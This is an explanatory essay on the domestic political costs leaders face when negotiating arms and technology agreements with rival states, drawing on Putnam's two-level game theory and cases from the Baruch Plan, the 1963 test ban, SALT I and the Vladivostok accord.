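# What leaders pay at home for negotiating with rival states on dangerous technology

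## What it costs a leader at home to negotiate with a rival

Leaders who negotiate with a hostile state over dangerous technology must defend it at home, and can lose support or even office. On 22 September 2026, the night before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Washington for a state visit, Senator Roger Wicker told the Senate that he would have advised President Trump not to invite Xi for "such a lavish welcome". Wicker chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee and belongs to Trump's party. According to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026), he hoped the two presidents would make some progress on trade and artificial intelligence, then called Xi a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator". *Xi's visit met with Republican criticism* (Talcott and Mueller, 2026) reported that the White House dismissed the criticism. Party loyalty does not explain much of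 what Wicker said, since he had also joined in criticising a Democratic president for meeting Xi (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Biden-Xi Meeting Should Bring Concrete Deliverables, Not More Concessions*, 2023).

The speech did Trump no measurable harm. But it put on record the doubts of a senator whose views on defence influence colleagues in the Senate, where just over a third of members can block a treaty.

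A domestic political cost is any loss a leader suffers at home for dealing with a rival, including lost votes or allies, concessions to opponents, the defeat of an agreement, or loss of office. A rival state is one that a country's government and public treat as a lasting security threat, as Americans treated the Soviet Union. These costs matter even when they never occur, because leaders anticipate them and scale back their proposals. President Kennedy wanted a ban on all nuclear tests but settled for a partial one in 1963. According to *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984), he did so because he could not win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, and believed the Senate would not approve a full ban without their support.

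Miller concluded from 25 years of US-Soviet talks that domestic obstacles regularly blocked agreements the two sides could otherwise have reached. He was writing in 1984, after a decade in which no major new arms treaty had come into force, and he might have judged the obstacles less harshly if the talks had recently gone better. He also acknowledged that the same obstacles protect a country from bad agreements.

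### Who can make a leader pay

Voters can punish a leader more heavily than anyone else can, but they seldom do so over a treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Most Americans supported the treaty, yet 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Such support protects a leader only weakly, because a crisis or a well-run campaign can quickly reverse it. Miller described an American public that feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and whose political mood depended on which fear was stronger that year.

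Legislators follow the negotiations more closely. They can vote an agreement down, withhold the money or laws it needs, or demand something in return for their support. They can also let an agreement fail by not voting on it. When public opposition to SALT II, the second US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, became clear in 1979, even senators who liked the treaty were glad to avoid a vote, according to Miller.

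A leader's own party can threaten his nomination. In 1976, while fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, President Ford stopped using the word "détente", the name for easing tension with Moscow, and put the nearly finished SALT II treaty on hold. Miller reckoned that election-year disruption like this, together with the roughly one year each new administration lost to reviewing everything, could make as many as two years in every four bad for arms control.

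Military chiefs and officials have the most influence early, while a government is still settling its position. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs made a broad programme of new strategic weapons a fairly explicit condition of their support for SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear arms. Officials can take their case to Congress or the press if they lose the internal argument, but if they win, they tend to testify for the treaty afterwards. The government then appears to have conceded less for military support than it did.

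Companies get involved when an agreement affects their business. Robert Strauss, who ran US trade negotiations in the late 1970s, said he spent as much time bargaining with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. The political scientist Robert Putnam quotes him in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which still frames most work on this subject. Putnam adds that when an agreement mainly helps or hurts a few groups, those groups have special influence over whether it survives. They can lobby legislators or withhold cooperation that the agreement needs.

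In states without free elections, the threat to a leader comes from rival elites, such as senior party figures, generals and security officials. Soviet officials privately told the Carter administration that their leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had "spilled political blood" to get the earlier Vladivostok arms accord and could not easily depart from it. Miller presents this as suggestive evidence, and it is no stronger than that, because the Soviets were resisting an American proposal at the time and had good reason to claim trouble at home.

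Talks with a rival can also help a leader at home. Richard Nixon found SALT I useful in 1972, when critics of the Vietnam War were attacking him and he wanted to look like a peacemaker. Putnam argues that the gain or loss depends on who already supports the leader. An agreement that offends his voters and pleases people who would never vote for him hurts him politically, even if the country as a whole benefits.

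### Bargaining abroad and at home at once

Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign counterpart at one level and with everyone at home whose consent he needs at the other. The two negotiations happen at the same time, because a leader consults at home before making an offer and keeps checking what he could get approved. "Ratification" in this theory covers much more than a formal vote. An army can reject an agreement by refusing to carry it out, and a trade union can do so by withholding the cooperation the agreement requires.

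A leader's win-set is the set of all agreements that would win approval at home. An agreement is possible only if it is in both sides' win-sets. Any change made at home would have to be renegotiated with the other side, so the choice at home is between the agreement as written and no agreement. People who think they can live comfortably without an agreement will therefore accept fewer possible agreements, which makes the win-set smaller.

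Arms control is a hard case, Putnam explained, because most domestic critics object that their leader is conceding too much. On many economic questions, a negotiator faces critics on both sides, and some may want what the foreign government is asking for. On arms, few do, so division at home mainly raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, where a leader who means to keep a promise cannot get it approved. Foreign governments fear this as much as cheating and often cannot tell the two apart.

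The one advantage of a small win-set is bargaining power. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". Someone who can truthfully say "my legislature would never accept that" is hard to pressure into conceding more. Political scientists call this Schelling's conjecture, and American negotiators have relied on it. During the talks that returned the Panama Canal to Panama, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

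A made-up case shows how the advantage works and what its limits are. States A and B are negotiating over how many inspections A may carry out each year at B's laboratories. A wants many and B wants few.

- A's legislature will approve any agreement with at least 20 inspections, and B's leaders will accept up to 60. Every number from 20 to 60 is possible. If the negotiators split the difference, they settle on 40.
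- A now requires a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority, and the extra legislators it needs want at least 40 inspections. The range narrows to between 40 and 60, and the midpoint rises to 50. A's negotiator has gained ten inspections by having less freedom.
- A then gives its most demanding legislators a veto, and they insist on 70. B still stops at 60. No number satisfies both sides, and A gets no inspections at all.

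The assumption that the two sides split the difference is there to simplify the arithmetic. Putnam's diagram shows only that, as one side's win-set narrows, the range of possible agreements shifts towards that side and then disappears.

On these figures A would do best with a minimum just under 60, but A does not know B's limit. Suppose A thinks B's limit is equally likely to be 60 or 45. With a minimum of 40, A always gets an agreement, for either 50 inspections or 42.5, an average of about 46. With a minimum of 50, A gets 55 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 27.5. The higher minimum strengthens A's bargaining position but gives A a worse average result, because A does not know B's limit. Such ignorance is common. Putnam cites a study of international crises in which governments that tried to assess each other's internal politics "did pretty miserably".

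Leaders also have reason to mislead one another about opposition at home. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* distinguishes purely tactical moves from deceiving the other side about facts, as when a buyer lies about his income. A leader who exaggerates the opposition in his parliament is deceiving the other side about facts. On Putnam's account, a leader does best to convince the other side that the proposed agreement will pass but one slightly better for them will not. Before an economic summit in 1978, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn to help persuade the West German chancellor that ending US oil price controls at once was politically impossible, but that ending them by 1981 could be done.

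Leaders can also block agreements that their countries would accept. In 1919, President Wilson refused certain reservations to the Versailles peace treaty. By Putnam's reading of the evidence, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have supported the treaty with those reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted them.

### What a US president can sign, and who can stop it

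Approval rules strongly affect the size of a leader's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, and a US president has some choice among those rules. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018) divides binding agreements into treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and executive agreements, which do not. Congress can authorise an executive agreement, or the president can rely on his constitutional powers alone. The president can also make a non-binding commitment, which has political force but creates no legal duty.

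| Route | Approval it needs | Who can block or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | 34 senators, if all 100 vote; Senate leaders who never schedule a vote |
| Agreement approved by both chambers | A majority in the House and in the Senate | A majority in either chamber |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None from Congress | Congress, by refusing money or laws the agreement needs; a later president, by withdrawing |
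| Non-binding commitment | None from Congress | Congress, by the same means; a later president, by dropping it |

The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. A law guide from Emory Libraries explains that senators vote on a resolution giving their consent before the president ratifies. A president who changes his mind after that vote, or loses office before ratifying, can leave an approved treaty unratified.

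Neither the subject of an agreement nor its importance settles which route a president must take, so fear of losing a vote can lead him to choose a less formal one. Miller suggested relying less on formal treaties and more on routine, quiet consultation, such as the US-Soviet commission that handled questions about compliance with SALT, because such work attracts far less domestic opposition. But an agreement that no legislator has voted for has few defenders in Congress when the next president arrives, so the leader may only have delayed the opposition until his successor's term.

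A British prime minister faces an easier formal test than an American president because ratifying a treaty doesn't require a two-thirds vote. Ministers ratify treaties after laying them before Parliament, though the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. Party discipline usually gives the government a majority for any laws the agreement requires. In Putnam's theory, such discipline widens the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. It also means that the main threat to a prime minister comes from his own ministers and backbenchers, who can force him out between elections.

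A Chinese leader has no competitive election to lose, and the Communist Party controls the legislative committee that formally approves treaties. If he answers to anyone, it is to other members of the elite. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that this changes what a leader has to prove, because voters know much less about foreign affairs than their president and have to decide whether to trust him, while senior figures in an authoritarian regime tend to be experienced and well informed. By Putnam's reasoning, greater freedom at home has a drawback abroad, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that domestic pressure limits what they can accept.

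### Hawks, doves and the price of approval

Two leaders can reach the same agreement with a rival and lose different amounts of support at home. A hawk is a politician known for preferring pressure and military strength in dealing with rivals, as Reagan was when he became president in 1981. A dove is known for preferring compromise and cooperation, like Goldfien's example of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who negotiated with Reagan. Researchers have repeatedly tested the claim, called the hawk's advantage, that hawks lose less support at home than doves for the same conciliatory act.

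Most senators cannot judge whether a rival will keep its word. Kreps and colleagues point out that a president who is dovish enough might want to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so senators learn little from his assurance that an agreement is safe. He needs an endorser, a legislator or official with expert standing whose approval persuades others. A chairman of the Armed Services Committee who vouched for an arms agreement would be one, so a president has reason to care what somebody like Wicker thinks.

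Endorsers and wavering legislators often want something in return for their support. A side payment is a concession on another matter that a leader makes to win that support. The Carter White House offered public works projects, among other inducements, to senators who were undecided about the Panama Canal treaty. In arms control, the side payment is usually defence spending. Colleagues may know that a president won a senator's endorsement this way and still find it credible if the senator is hawkish enough, presumably because such a senator would demand too much for backing an agreement he thought dangerous.

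Kreps and colleagues call the extra amount a dove has to pay the ratification premium. Nixon, a hawk, went to China in 1972. If the more dovish Hubert Humphrey had won the 1968 election, they write, he could have gone too, "but his ticket would have been more expensive". The premium shows up in new spending on weapons that an agreement doesn't cover, which can offset part of the cuts the president negotiated, so it can't be seen in a list of treaties approved and rejected.

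## 1945 to 1963: from the first plan to control the atom bomb to the test ban

Congress limited what the United States could offer on nuclear weapons before talks with the Soviet Union had properly begun. In December 1945 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, agreed in Moscow to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The communiqué listed the exchange of scientific information first among the commission's tasks and inspection last. This alarmed Americans who believed that the bomb depended on a secret the Soviets lacked. According to Papers Past's *Second Thoughts*, a newspaper report from that week, senior figures in President Truman's administration called the communiqué a "Munich pact with Russia". Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator on foreign policy, went to see Truman and came away with a statement, which Truman approved before its release, that there would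 be full security at each stage and that Congress would have to approve every phase.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Byrnes did too little to win over Congress before he started negotiating. He also left key passages about staged control out of the American proposal in Moscow and had to put them back. The episode damaged his standing with Truman.

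### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American policy. The committee's technical advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the drafting. They were led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority. They began with the problem that most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors who found a country processing uranium could not tell what it intended.

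The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March, therefore proposed taking the dangerous steps away from national governments. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could produce bomb material. Governments could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless in weapons. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, the rest of the world would know at once, and the advisers estimated that that government would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat. They also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Other scientists soon objected that denaturing was a weak point, and it never became a reliable safeguard.

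The report contained no punishments. The advisers thought that question too political for a technical group, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress. But according to a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, they left punishments out because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe say Truman chose him largely because he was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had given written assurances that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress.

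Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but let private companies go on mining and refining uranium under its supervision. He wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Above all, he demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. When a reporter asked Truman whether his endorsement covered the veto, he said it covered "all the provisions which are in it", according to an American Presidency Project transcript.

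Congress influenced the choice of Baruch, but there is much less evidence that it wanted the sanctions he proposed. Wu traces them to Baruch. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed them, and two of the three military chiefs Baruch consulted, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, had doubts. Baruch briefed a Senate committee only two days before his speech, after Truman had approved the plan. He had earlier wanted to propose disarmament covering all weapons, and Wu suggests strict penalties may have compensated him for losing that argument. Vanity probably mattered too, since Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report.

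The Senate might not have approved Baruch's proposal. When American officials negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, they insisted on a veto because they would not let other countries order American troops into action, and they assumed Congress would not either. Baruch was offering to give up part of that protection in a treaty that would need Congress's consent.

Fear of giving away the secret had a more direct effect. In an early survey described by Eberhart (2020), respondents overwhelmingly opposed UN control of the bomb, and most thought it meant handing the secret to foreigners. Scientists explained that the basic science was already public, but they persuaded few people. In the summer of 1946, Congress banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed.

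American negotiators had to withhold information until late in the process while asking the Soviet Union to disclose its own at the start. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviets could bargain only with American ignorance of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, wanted them to reveal both before he decided whether to continue. Truman dismissed Wallace in September 1946, after he publicly attacked the administration's policy towards the Soviet Union.

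Stalin would almost certainly have refused the milder version as well. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its weapons within three months and left each government to punish violators under its own laws. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet position, but the cables do not show that he expected or wanted an agreement. At the end of December the UN commission approved a report based largely on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made further progress impossible.

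Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough to cause it. An inspection system open enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to risks that Stalin thought intolerable. So American domestic politics probably did not prevent an agreement, but it did make it easier for the Soviets to refuse one. Baruch made the veto so prominent that they could argue about the rights of great powers instead of explaining what inspections they would accept. In 1947 the Soviets suggested that the control body might decide some matters by majority vote, and Wu thinks American negotiators missed a chance to find out what that meant.

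### Stevenson's proposal and Eisenhower's moratorium

By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a broad disarmament treaty. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified documents that the United States did not want one. Scholars often treat arms talks as a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. Evangelista argued that these talks were instead a case of Deadlock, in which at least one side would rather keep arming even if the other kept its word. A government in that position can use opposition at home as an excuse.

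Nuclear testing was harder to leave to diplomats, because the public had begun to worry about fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In April 1956 Adlai Stevenson, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, proposed that the United States stop testing hydrogen bombs first, and resume if other countries did not follow. He returned to the idea that autumn as the party's candidate. Vice President Richard Nixon and other Republicans attacked it as naive and dangerous. Stevenson was also running against Eisenhower, now president, whose military judgement few voters were inclined to question.

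In October the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, made things worse for Stevenson by writing to Eisenhower in support of a test ban and referring to prominent Americans who favoured one. Eisenhower publicly rebuked him for interfering in an American election, and Republicans could now associate Stevenson's proposal with Moscow. Eisenhower won by about 15 percentage points. He had already been well ahead, and the crises in Hungary and Suez dominated the last two weeks of the campaign, so although the proposal may have lost Stevenson some votes, it did not decide the election.

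In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend all American nuclear tests for a year from the opening of talks on a permanent ban. The talks began on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then neither country tested for almost three years.

Stevenson and Eisenhower did not propose quite the same thing, so this is a less clear case of the hawk's advantage than it looks. Stevenson wanted the United States to stop testing first, whereas Eisenhower was responding to a halt that the Soviet Union had announced in March 1958, and he tied his offer to negotiations. By then a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists had concluded that monitoring a ban was feasible. Lewis Strauss, the most determined opponent of a halt inside the government, had just left the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower was also in his second term and could not run again. His reputation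 surely helped, but it is hard to say how much.

No treaty required the moratorium. Khrushchev ended it in September 1961 with a long series of tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion ever set off. American critics of arms control cited this for years as proof that the Soviets could prepare in secret and then abandon an agreement.

### From a full ban to a partial one

President Kennedy inherited talks that had stalled over underground tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect a test in the air, but seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. At one stage they had asked for 20 visits a year. Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962, and by early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven.

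Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American figure because he thought Arthur Dean, a US negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that a few inspections would be enough. Dean denied saying this. In the spring of 1963 Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor acting as a go-between, that he had talked his reluctant colleagues into three inspections and the Americans had then asked for more. He said this had made him look foolish. Khrushchev had an obvious reason to exaggerate his difficulties, but a leader who has used up political support at home on one concession will find it harder to win agreement for another.

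A compromise of five inspections would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed how large an area inspectors could search, who would choose the sites or how the visits would work. Kennedy also faced senators who thought seven inspections were too few.

Kennedy retreated from a full test ban to a partial one partly because the Joint Chiefs resisted a full ban, as Miller stresses, but also because Khrushchev changed his position. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, which he now called a cover for spying, and said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Eisenhower had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered a partial ban in 1962, but the Soviets had refused both times. Now Kennedy could have a treaty that needed no inspectors on Soviet soil.

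American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders. There are no inspections, and each government relies on its own instruments. The treaty has no end date, but a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The preamble commits the three governments to seek an end to all tests.

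### How Kennedy won the Senate

Kennedy had started preparing the public before the talks opened. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between their leaders. Kennedy defended the treaty on television the day after negotiators finished it, and encouraged Cousins and others to organise a citizens' campaign of advertisements and letters. Polls showed that about half of Americans supported the treaty in July and roughly 80 percent by September.

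He also involved senators early. About a third had sponsored a resolution in May calling for a ban on tests in the air and under water, so Kennedy knew this version had support. Secretary of State Dean Rusk took senators from both parties to the signing in Moscow on 5 August, although Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, declined to go.

The Joint Chiefs were a harder audience. They told senators that the treaty had military disadvantages, but that they could accept these for the sake of better relations if the government adopted four safeguards:

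- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their best scientists;
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviets broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a hawk on defence who sat on the Armed Services Committee and the joint committee that oversaw atomic energy, pressed the administration to specify how it would carry these out. He announced his support in September, once he had the assurances he wanted. This resembles the side payment to a hawkish endorser that Kreps and colleagues describe. Jackson used the same position to much greater effect in the 1970s. Kennedy put his own assurances in a letter to the Senate's party leaders, and Dirksen then publicly backed the treaty.

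Opponents of the test ban treaty had a serious case. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued that the United States needed atmospheric tests to design a missile defence. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, also opposed the treaty. Critics said the Soviets had learned more than the Americans about very large explosions from their 1961 and 1962 tests, and that the treaty would preserve that lead. They also argued that without atmospheric tests, the United States could not be sure its missile silos and radars would survive an attack. They warned that the Soviets might cheat by testing far out in space, or secretly prepare another sudden series of tests like the one in 1961.

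Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States had the larger and more varied arsenal, so a ban would tend to preserve its lead. It had chosen not to build the largest bombs because several smaller ones did more damage. The main obstacles to missile defence were in radar and in telling warheads from decoys, and engineers could work on both without atmospheric explosions. Cheating by testing in deep space would be slow and expensive, and a government that could legally test underground had little reason to risk it. McNamara's answer was strong on cheating but weaker on silos and radars, where officials relied on calculation and underground experiments in place of measurements they could no longer make.

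The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. According to figures compiled by Kreps and colleagues, 83 percent of voting Democrats and 76 percent of voting Republicans supported it, so party made little difference. Richard Russell, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, voted against it. At least 15 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat the treaty. Kennedy may have given the Chiefs more than he needed to, but he could not have known that in August, and without the safeguards they might have testified against him.

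Miller judged that the treaty protected the environment but did little to restrain the superpowers' weapons programmes, and the number of tests largely supports his view. The United States carried out roughly 115 underground tests before the signing and about 700 more by the time it stopped testing in 1992. It averaged around 45 a year from 1964 to 1969, almost double its average for tests of every kind between 1951 and 1958. The Soviet Union carried out only two underground tests before the treaty and nearly 500 after it.

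The United States had already carried out more than 50 underground tests in 1962, before anyone asked Kennedy to promise the safeguards, so the safeguards did not create this programme. The treaty seems to have slowed the Soviets for a while, since they had little experience of testing underground. They went from nearly 80 tests in 1962 to nine in 1964, and stayed below 20 a year for the rest of the decade. Neither country tested in the atmosphere again, which ended the main source of new fallout from their programmes and ruled out explosions on the scale of 1961. The safeguard on detection made the treaty easier to enforce, because it supported satellites that could spot nuclear explosions.

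The treaty still had value for public health, but the safeguards made it much less useful for slowing the development of new weapons. They also gave the laboratories and the military a promise that they could use against any later president who wanted to ban underground tests as well.

Voters rewarded support for the treaty more than they punished it. In 1964 the Democrats ran a television advertisement attacking Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, for voting against the treaty. In 1956, by contrast, Stevenson had been on the defensive over testing.

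### Khrushchev's critics

Khrushchev had to worry about generals, party rivals and a powerful ally, though he had no legislature to persuade. Evangelista notes that Soviet supporters of arms agreements often had to tell critics at home that the country was strong enough to accept them safely. Some Western analysts believed these claims, even though the nuclear balance at the time heavily favoured the United States, so an argument that reassured Soviet generals could alarm American generals.

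The generals' main quarrel with Khrushchev was over manpower. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men and rely more on missiles, which threatened the careers of many officers. He suspended the cuts during the Berlin crisis of 1961, then spoke of further reductions at the end of 1963. The military had less reason to object to the test ban, because Soviet scientists had just finished two years of very large tests and could keep testing underground.

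China's leaders openly attacked the treaty. They were still working on their first bomb and saw the ban as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep others out. In July 1963, Soviet officials negotiated the ban with the Americans and British and also held bitter talks in Moscow with a Chinese delegation over the future of the communist movement. On 31 July the Chinese government called the treaty a fraud, and it soon revealed that in 1959 the Soviet Union had broken a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb. These attacks hurt Khrushchev's claim to lead world communism, but they also gave him a reason to sign, since a success with Washington would show that his policy of coexistence worked.

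Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. They complained about his failed farm policies, his reorganisation of the party, his rudeness and his habit of taking decisions alone. On foreign policy, an indictment drafted for the occasion blamed him for risking war over Suez, Berlin and Cuba, which is almost the opposite of conceding too much. The quarrel with China also counted against him. The test ban had made that quarrel worse, so it may have contributed a little to his fall, but there is no good evidence that it did more. China tested its first bomb two days after he fell. The new Soviet leaders tried and failed to repair relations with Beijing that November, but they kept the test ban.

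## 1969 to 1980: Nixon, Ford, Carter and limits on nuclear missiles

The test ban did not limit the missiles that carry nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built them quickly in the following years. By the time Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union nearly matched the United States in long-range land-based missiles. The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, that November. Nixon won approval for the first two agreements in 1972, with only two senators voting against each. Gerald Ford and then Jimmy Carter worked on a third, SALT II. Carter signed it in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it.

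### What SALT I limited and what it left free

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A country that can't shield itself has a strong reason not to attack, because it would suffer retaliation. Its rival also has less reason to build extra missiles to overwhelm its defences.

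The Interim Agreement set a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The Soviet Union was allowed more of them, with about 1,600 on land to the Americans' 1,054 and a ceiling of 950 at sea to the Americans' 710. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and instruments, and that both promised not to interfere. Neither side would admit inspectors.

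The agreement didn't cover bombers, of which the United States had far more, or American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. It also set no limit on the number of warheads a missile could carry. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which are warheads that one missile can send to different targets. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

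This gap mattered because freezing the number of launchers does not remove the incentive to strike first that multiple warheads create. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, all in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

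Engineers had designed MIRVs largely to get past missile defences. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat, argued in the Congressional Record that the ABM Treaty had therefore removed most of the reason for building them. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, strongly opposed a ban on MIRVs. Miller writes that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, failed to pursue one partly because winning over Laird and the Chiefs would have meant sacrificing too much. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for the lack of a ban, but Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, concluded with regret that his own side had never seriously tried to get one.

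Both explanations are partly right. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban that still allowed testing, which would have let them catch up. Domestic opposition may not have blocked any agreement that Moscow would have accepted, but it kept Washington from finding out. By Miller's figures, the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980 and the Soviet number tripled.

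### What Nixon paid

Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist. By January 1972 his officials were hearing that no more than 20 senators would vote against an agreement, in a Senate that Democrats held by 55 seats to 45. Nixon wanted a much bigger margin in an election year.

To meet last-minute demands from the Joint Chiefs and Laird, the administration agreed to fund a new missile submarine, the Trident, and a new long-range bomber, the B-1, and to increase other parts of the defence budget. Kreps and colleagues point out that Nixon gave up little by agreeing. Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised, and Nixon had asked Congress for more Trident money before he signed anything.

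Nixon also tried to win over the hawks in Congress. Shortly before the Moscow summit, Kissinger met Senator Henry Jackson, who had extracted detailed assurances from Kennedy over the test ban, and John Stennis, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Nixon told his staff to approach conservative senators and commentators one by one and stress that the military fully supported him. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, expected trouble from the Republican right but thought it manageable because "they have nowhere else to go", though four years later they could turn to Ronald Reagan.

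Jackson objected to the unequal numbers. In his amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement, he asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. He warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could, if it left American forces vulnerable, jeopardise the country's "supreme national interests", a phrase that echoed the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause. He also called for a vigorous programme of research and modernisation.

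The Senate debate on 14 September was mainly about what equality meant (Congressional Record, 1972). Muskie wanted Jackson's amendment to call for "overall equality", which would have let negotiators weigh American strengths against Soviet ones. Kissinger had supplied the figures for that argument in June, when he said that the United States had twice as many warheads and that the Soviet Union needed three submarines for every two American ones to keep the same number on patrol. Senator Harold Hughes complained that the Senate had approved money for Trident two weeks earlier and was now proposing to treat improved Soviet weapons as a threat. The amendment passed by 56 votes to 35. The White House said it was consistent with American policy but declined to endorse its sponsors' interpretation.

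By then the Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, on 3 August. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the two opponents, James Buckley and James Allen, called it immoral to give up an available defence. Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both chambers as an executive agreement, so it needed only simple majorities. It passed the Senate by the same margin, 88 to 2, and the House by 329 to 7. One senator who announced that he would vote against it read out Nixon's 1968 campaign speeches, which had warned that mere parity with the Soviets would do the country "incalculable damage".

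Afterwards the administration purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the government's main office for such talks, partly to please hawks. This too suited Nixon's inclinations. His largest concession was probably the promise that the next agreement would be equal. Jackson had accepted an unequal one on that basis, and Nixon's successors would have to honour the promise.

### Ford, Vladivostok and the 1976 primaries

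Nixon resigned in August 1974, and Ford met Brezhnev in the Soviet port of Vladivostok that November. They agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The agreement was to run through 1985, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Brezhnev had dropped his demand to count American aircraft in Europe, and Ford had stopped asking for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles.

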